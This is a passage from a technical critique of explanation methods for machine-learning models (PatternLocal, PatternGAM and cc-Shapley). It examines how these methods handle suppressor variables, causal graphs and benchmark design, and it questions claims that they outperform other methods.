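| LIME | 0.829 | 0.03 | 0.804 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.11 | 0.834 | 0.46 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.898 | 0.10 | 0.842 | 0.45 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.869 | 0.04 | 0.815 | 0.00 |

On complete maps, PatternLocal did worse than the edge filter. Above the threshold, it had the best earth mover's score, but integrated gradients placed a much larger share of importance inside the lesions. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

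Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the threshold is realistic because people look mainly at the most important regions. They also point out that integrated gradients varied greatly between slices, and that its top pixels were in the right place only about half the time. Superpixels also put PatternLocal at a disadvantage, because a segment that contains a small lesion also contains healthy tissue. But the ranking depends on the threshold, so a fair comparison would fix the threshold in advance or report results for several values.

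The method also needs training data that resemble the input, and each feature has to mean roughly the same thing in every case. Brain scans can be aligned so that this holds, but in holiday photographs the same pixel may show a face in one image and the sky in another. The published abstract mentions a further test on EEG recordings of imagined movements, where the explanations were "physiologically plausible", which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

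### PatternGAM

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a surface for a pair of features. Many people consider GAMs interpretable because they can plot the curves. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) object that a curve can slope steeply even if its feature is unrelated to the target.

In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, the model needs a falling curve for age to correct for the rise. A doctor who sees this curve may conclude that older people are less at risk.

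Clark and colleagues apply the Pattern idea to the curves. They calculate the covariance between each curve's contribution and the model's total, where the total is on the scale on which the contributions add up (the log-odds, for a classifier). Since the raw curves can have very different scales, they also refit each curve to the target on its own:

new curve_j(x_j) = b_j · old curve_j(x_j) + d_j.

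A logistic regression with the old curve as its only input determines b_j and d_j. If x_j is independent of the target, b_j is zero and the new curve is flat.

The Gaussian example is a GAM with two straight lines, whose slopes are 6.94 for x1 and −7.03 for x2. After refitting, the slope for x2 is zero and the slope for x1 falls to 2.5, the correct change in log-odds for someone who knows only x1. The new curves therefore no longer add up to the model's prediction, so a user cannot reconstruct it by plugging a patient's values into them.

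Separate refitting has the same blind spot as the SAP, because a feature that matters only in combination gets a flat curve. For pairs, Clark and colleagues offer additional procedures, including PatternQLR for polynomial models. The XOR problem with a suppressor shows why polynomial terms help. Its best model expands to

x1·x2 + x1·x3 − x2·x3 − x3².

Only the first term has a nonzero covariance with the output. A Pattern score for each term would therefore assign importance to the pair x1 and x2 and none to any term that contains the suppressor.

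Clark and colleagues report that in XAI-TRIS, PatternGAM improved significantly on popular attribution methods and on the usual reading of GAM curves. They also applied it to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. In a model of patient mortality, they distinguish classical suppressors from "negative suppressors", which are somewhat informative but which the model uses in the opposite direction. Features in a third group, which they call indirect causes, predict mortality on their own but add nothing to the other features. The method cannot show that these features are causes, since x2 in the Gaussian example with ε = 0.632 behaves in exactly this way without causing anything.

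Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) also urge restraint in describing GAMs as interpretable. Their paper, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reviews several ways in which the data fail to determine the curves. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* changes the model instead of the explanation, by penalising correlations between the features' contributions during training. This can reduce accuracy substantially when a suppressor is useful. If the curves in the Gaussian example are straight lines, the correlation between the contributions has absolute value 0.53 for any nonzero slopes, so the penalty disappears only if one slope is zero. Accuracy then falls from 96.9% to at most 86.8%.

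### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe point out that the Pattern methods for linear models, GAMs and local surrogates essentially fit one feature at a time, so they can't in general credit features that are informative only together. Considering each feature in the context of the others would solve this, but it would also give suppressors credit again, and the data alone are not always enough to distinguish a suppressor from a feature that helps cause the target.

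Their method, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), uses the causal graph to decide. It observes the feature under study but sets the other features from outside, so the contribution of X_j in the context S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The method averages these contributions over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a variable from outside removes the influence of its usual causes, so the arrows that point to it in the graph are removed too. A collider without incoming arrows can no longer create a link between its causes.

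In the breakfast example, the context for the carbohydrate C is the glucose reading G. If someone just writes 129 on the form, the number contains no information about the patient, so knowing the breakfast doesn't help explain it. The context for G is C, and setting C gives the same result as observing it because nothing in the graph influences breakfast. The table compares both kinds of Shapley value for a reading of 129, with an average risk of 15%.

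| Breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Ordinary score, G | Ordinary score, C | cc-Shapley, G | cc-Shapley, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 99.8% | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0 |
| 110 g | Below 0.01% | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |

The glucose score still depends on the breakfast, but the breakfast gets no credit of its own, so the scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the feature and its context differently.

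Other causal versions of Shapley values solve the problem less well. Jung and co-authors intervene on all the features, including the one under study. Since neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes, both get zero, even though the glucose reading is useful. Heskes and co-authors do the same but explain the model's output instead of the disease, and breakfast again gets a misleading negative score. A modified version of a method by Frye and co-authors gives the right answer here, but it treats an intermediate variable differently depending on whether the feature causes the target or the target causes the feature.

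Martin and Haufe also simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with their body mass index (BMI). Blood glucose and average blood sugar depend on both BMI and diabetes. Under ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI appeared to lower the risk. With cc-Shapley, the score for BMI equals the association between BMI and diabetes when BMI is considered alone. For a BMI of 35, the score is about 0.14, because the risk is 27% and the average is 13%.

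A larger experiment used 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and compared the coefficient of X1 alone with its coefficient in the context of X2. When X2 acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, while setting it from outside left the coefficient unchanged. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley preserved a slight positive association between PKC and PKA that ordinary Shapley values had obscured. These data have no ground truth, and agreement with the single-feature association does not independently confirm the result, because the cc-Shapley formula includes that association.

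### If the graph is wrong

A wrong graph can reduce cc-Shapley to the ordinary Shapley value. This follows from Martin and Haufe's theorems, though they did not test the method with a deliberately wrong graph. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from breakfast and glucose to diabetes, as though both were causes. If all arrows run from the features towards the target and there are no hidden confounders, setting the context is equivalent to observing it, so the 10 g breakfast gets its ordinary Shapley value of 0.424 again.

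The data provide only weak evidence of this mistake. In the wrong graph, breakfast and diabetes could be independent only if two effects cancelled exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence. But in a small sample, nobody can distinguish exact independence from a weak association.

A wrong graph can also hide a real cause. Suppose a disease is the XOR of two bits. With the correct graph, each bit's score has magnitude 0.25. If the analyst draws the first bit as an effect of both the disease and the second bit, the first bit's score still has magnitude 0.25, but the second bit's score is zero. A researcher looking for genetic factors would then miss one of the two.

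Even when the suppressor x2 correctly gets zero, the causal graph can change the other scores. In the Gaussian example with input (0.5, −1), if x2 acts directly on x1, x1 gets 0.777 and x2 gets 0. If the sensors share a hidden source instead, x2 still gets 0, but x1 gets only 0.555, because setting x2 from outside gives no information about the noise in x1. The data and the optimal model are the same in both cases. Martin and Haufe assume that no such hidden source exists, which they acknowledge is typically an oversimplification.

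Computation is another obstacle. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models. The method also doesn't suit images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning and so can't serve as a node in the graph. Finally, the method describes the data-generating process rather than a particular trained network. Martin and Haufe suggest that the results should be similar for an accurate model, but a developer who wants to know whether one network relies on a watermark needs a different method.

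### Benchmarks built around the property

Haufe co-authored PatternLocal, PatternGAM and cc-Shapley, as well as XAI-TRIS and the study that created the artificial brain lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues describe both benchmarks as "specifically designed to assess XAI methods in the context of suppressor variables". This is reasonable, because a method should be tested on the problem it is meant to solve, but success on these benchmarks doesn't show that the method is better in general. The Pattern transformation's near-perfect results on the linear 64-pixel images are almost mathematically guaranteed, because those images follow the model from which its formula is derived.

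Tuning can add to the advantage. For each XAI-TRIS dataset and signal strength, Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings that brought the explanations closest to the known answer on validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and several gradient methods had none. The final scores came from separate test images, which prevents simple overfitting, but a hospital has no correct explanations to use for choosing a bandwidth. A fairer test would give every method a similar amount of tuning and apply the chosen settings to a new kind of data.

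The choice of metric can also favour a method. Clark and colleagues evaluated PatternGAM with a new version of earth mover's distance that doesn't penalise a method for missing features, on the view that a model may use only some of the informative ones. But this hides the main weakness of a method that looks at features one at a time, which is that it can miss informative features. Reporting recall as well would show how many it misses.

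A test becomes fully circular when it uses a method's output as the ground truth. *Multilayer meta-matching* examines whether training on other datasets distorts the explanations of brain-imaging models. For comparison, it trains a model on a full dataset, applies the Haufe transformation, and calls the result "pseudo ground truth". This is a reasonable way to check whether two models have similar patterns, but it can't show that either pattern is correct. If two brain connections mattered only in combination, both patterns could miss them and still agree.

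Testers outside the group could use data that break the methods' assumptions. For example, one feature could differ between the classes only in its spread, which would make its covariance with the target zero. The noise covariance could differ between regions of the data, or between the training data and the data used for the explanation. Testing several models of the same data would also help, since the Pattern transformation passes the Gaussian test for the optimal model but fails it for a model that ignores x2.
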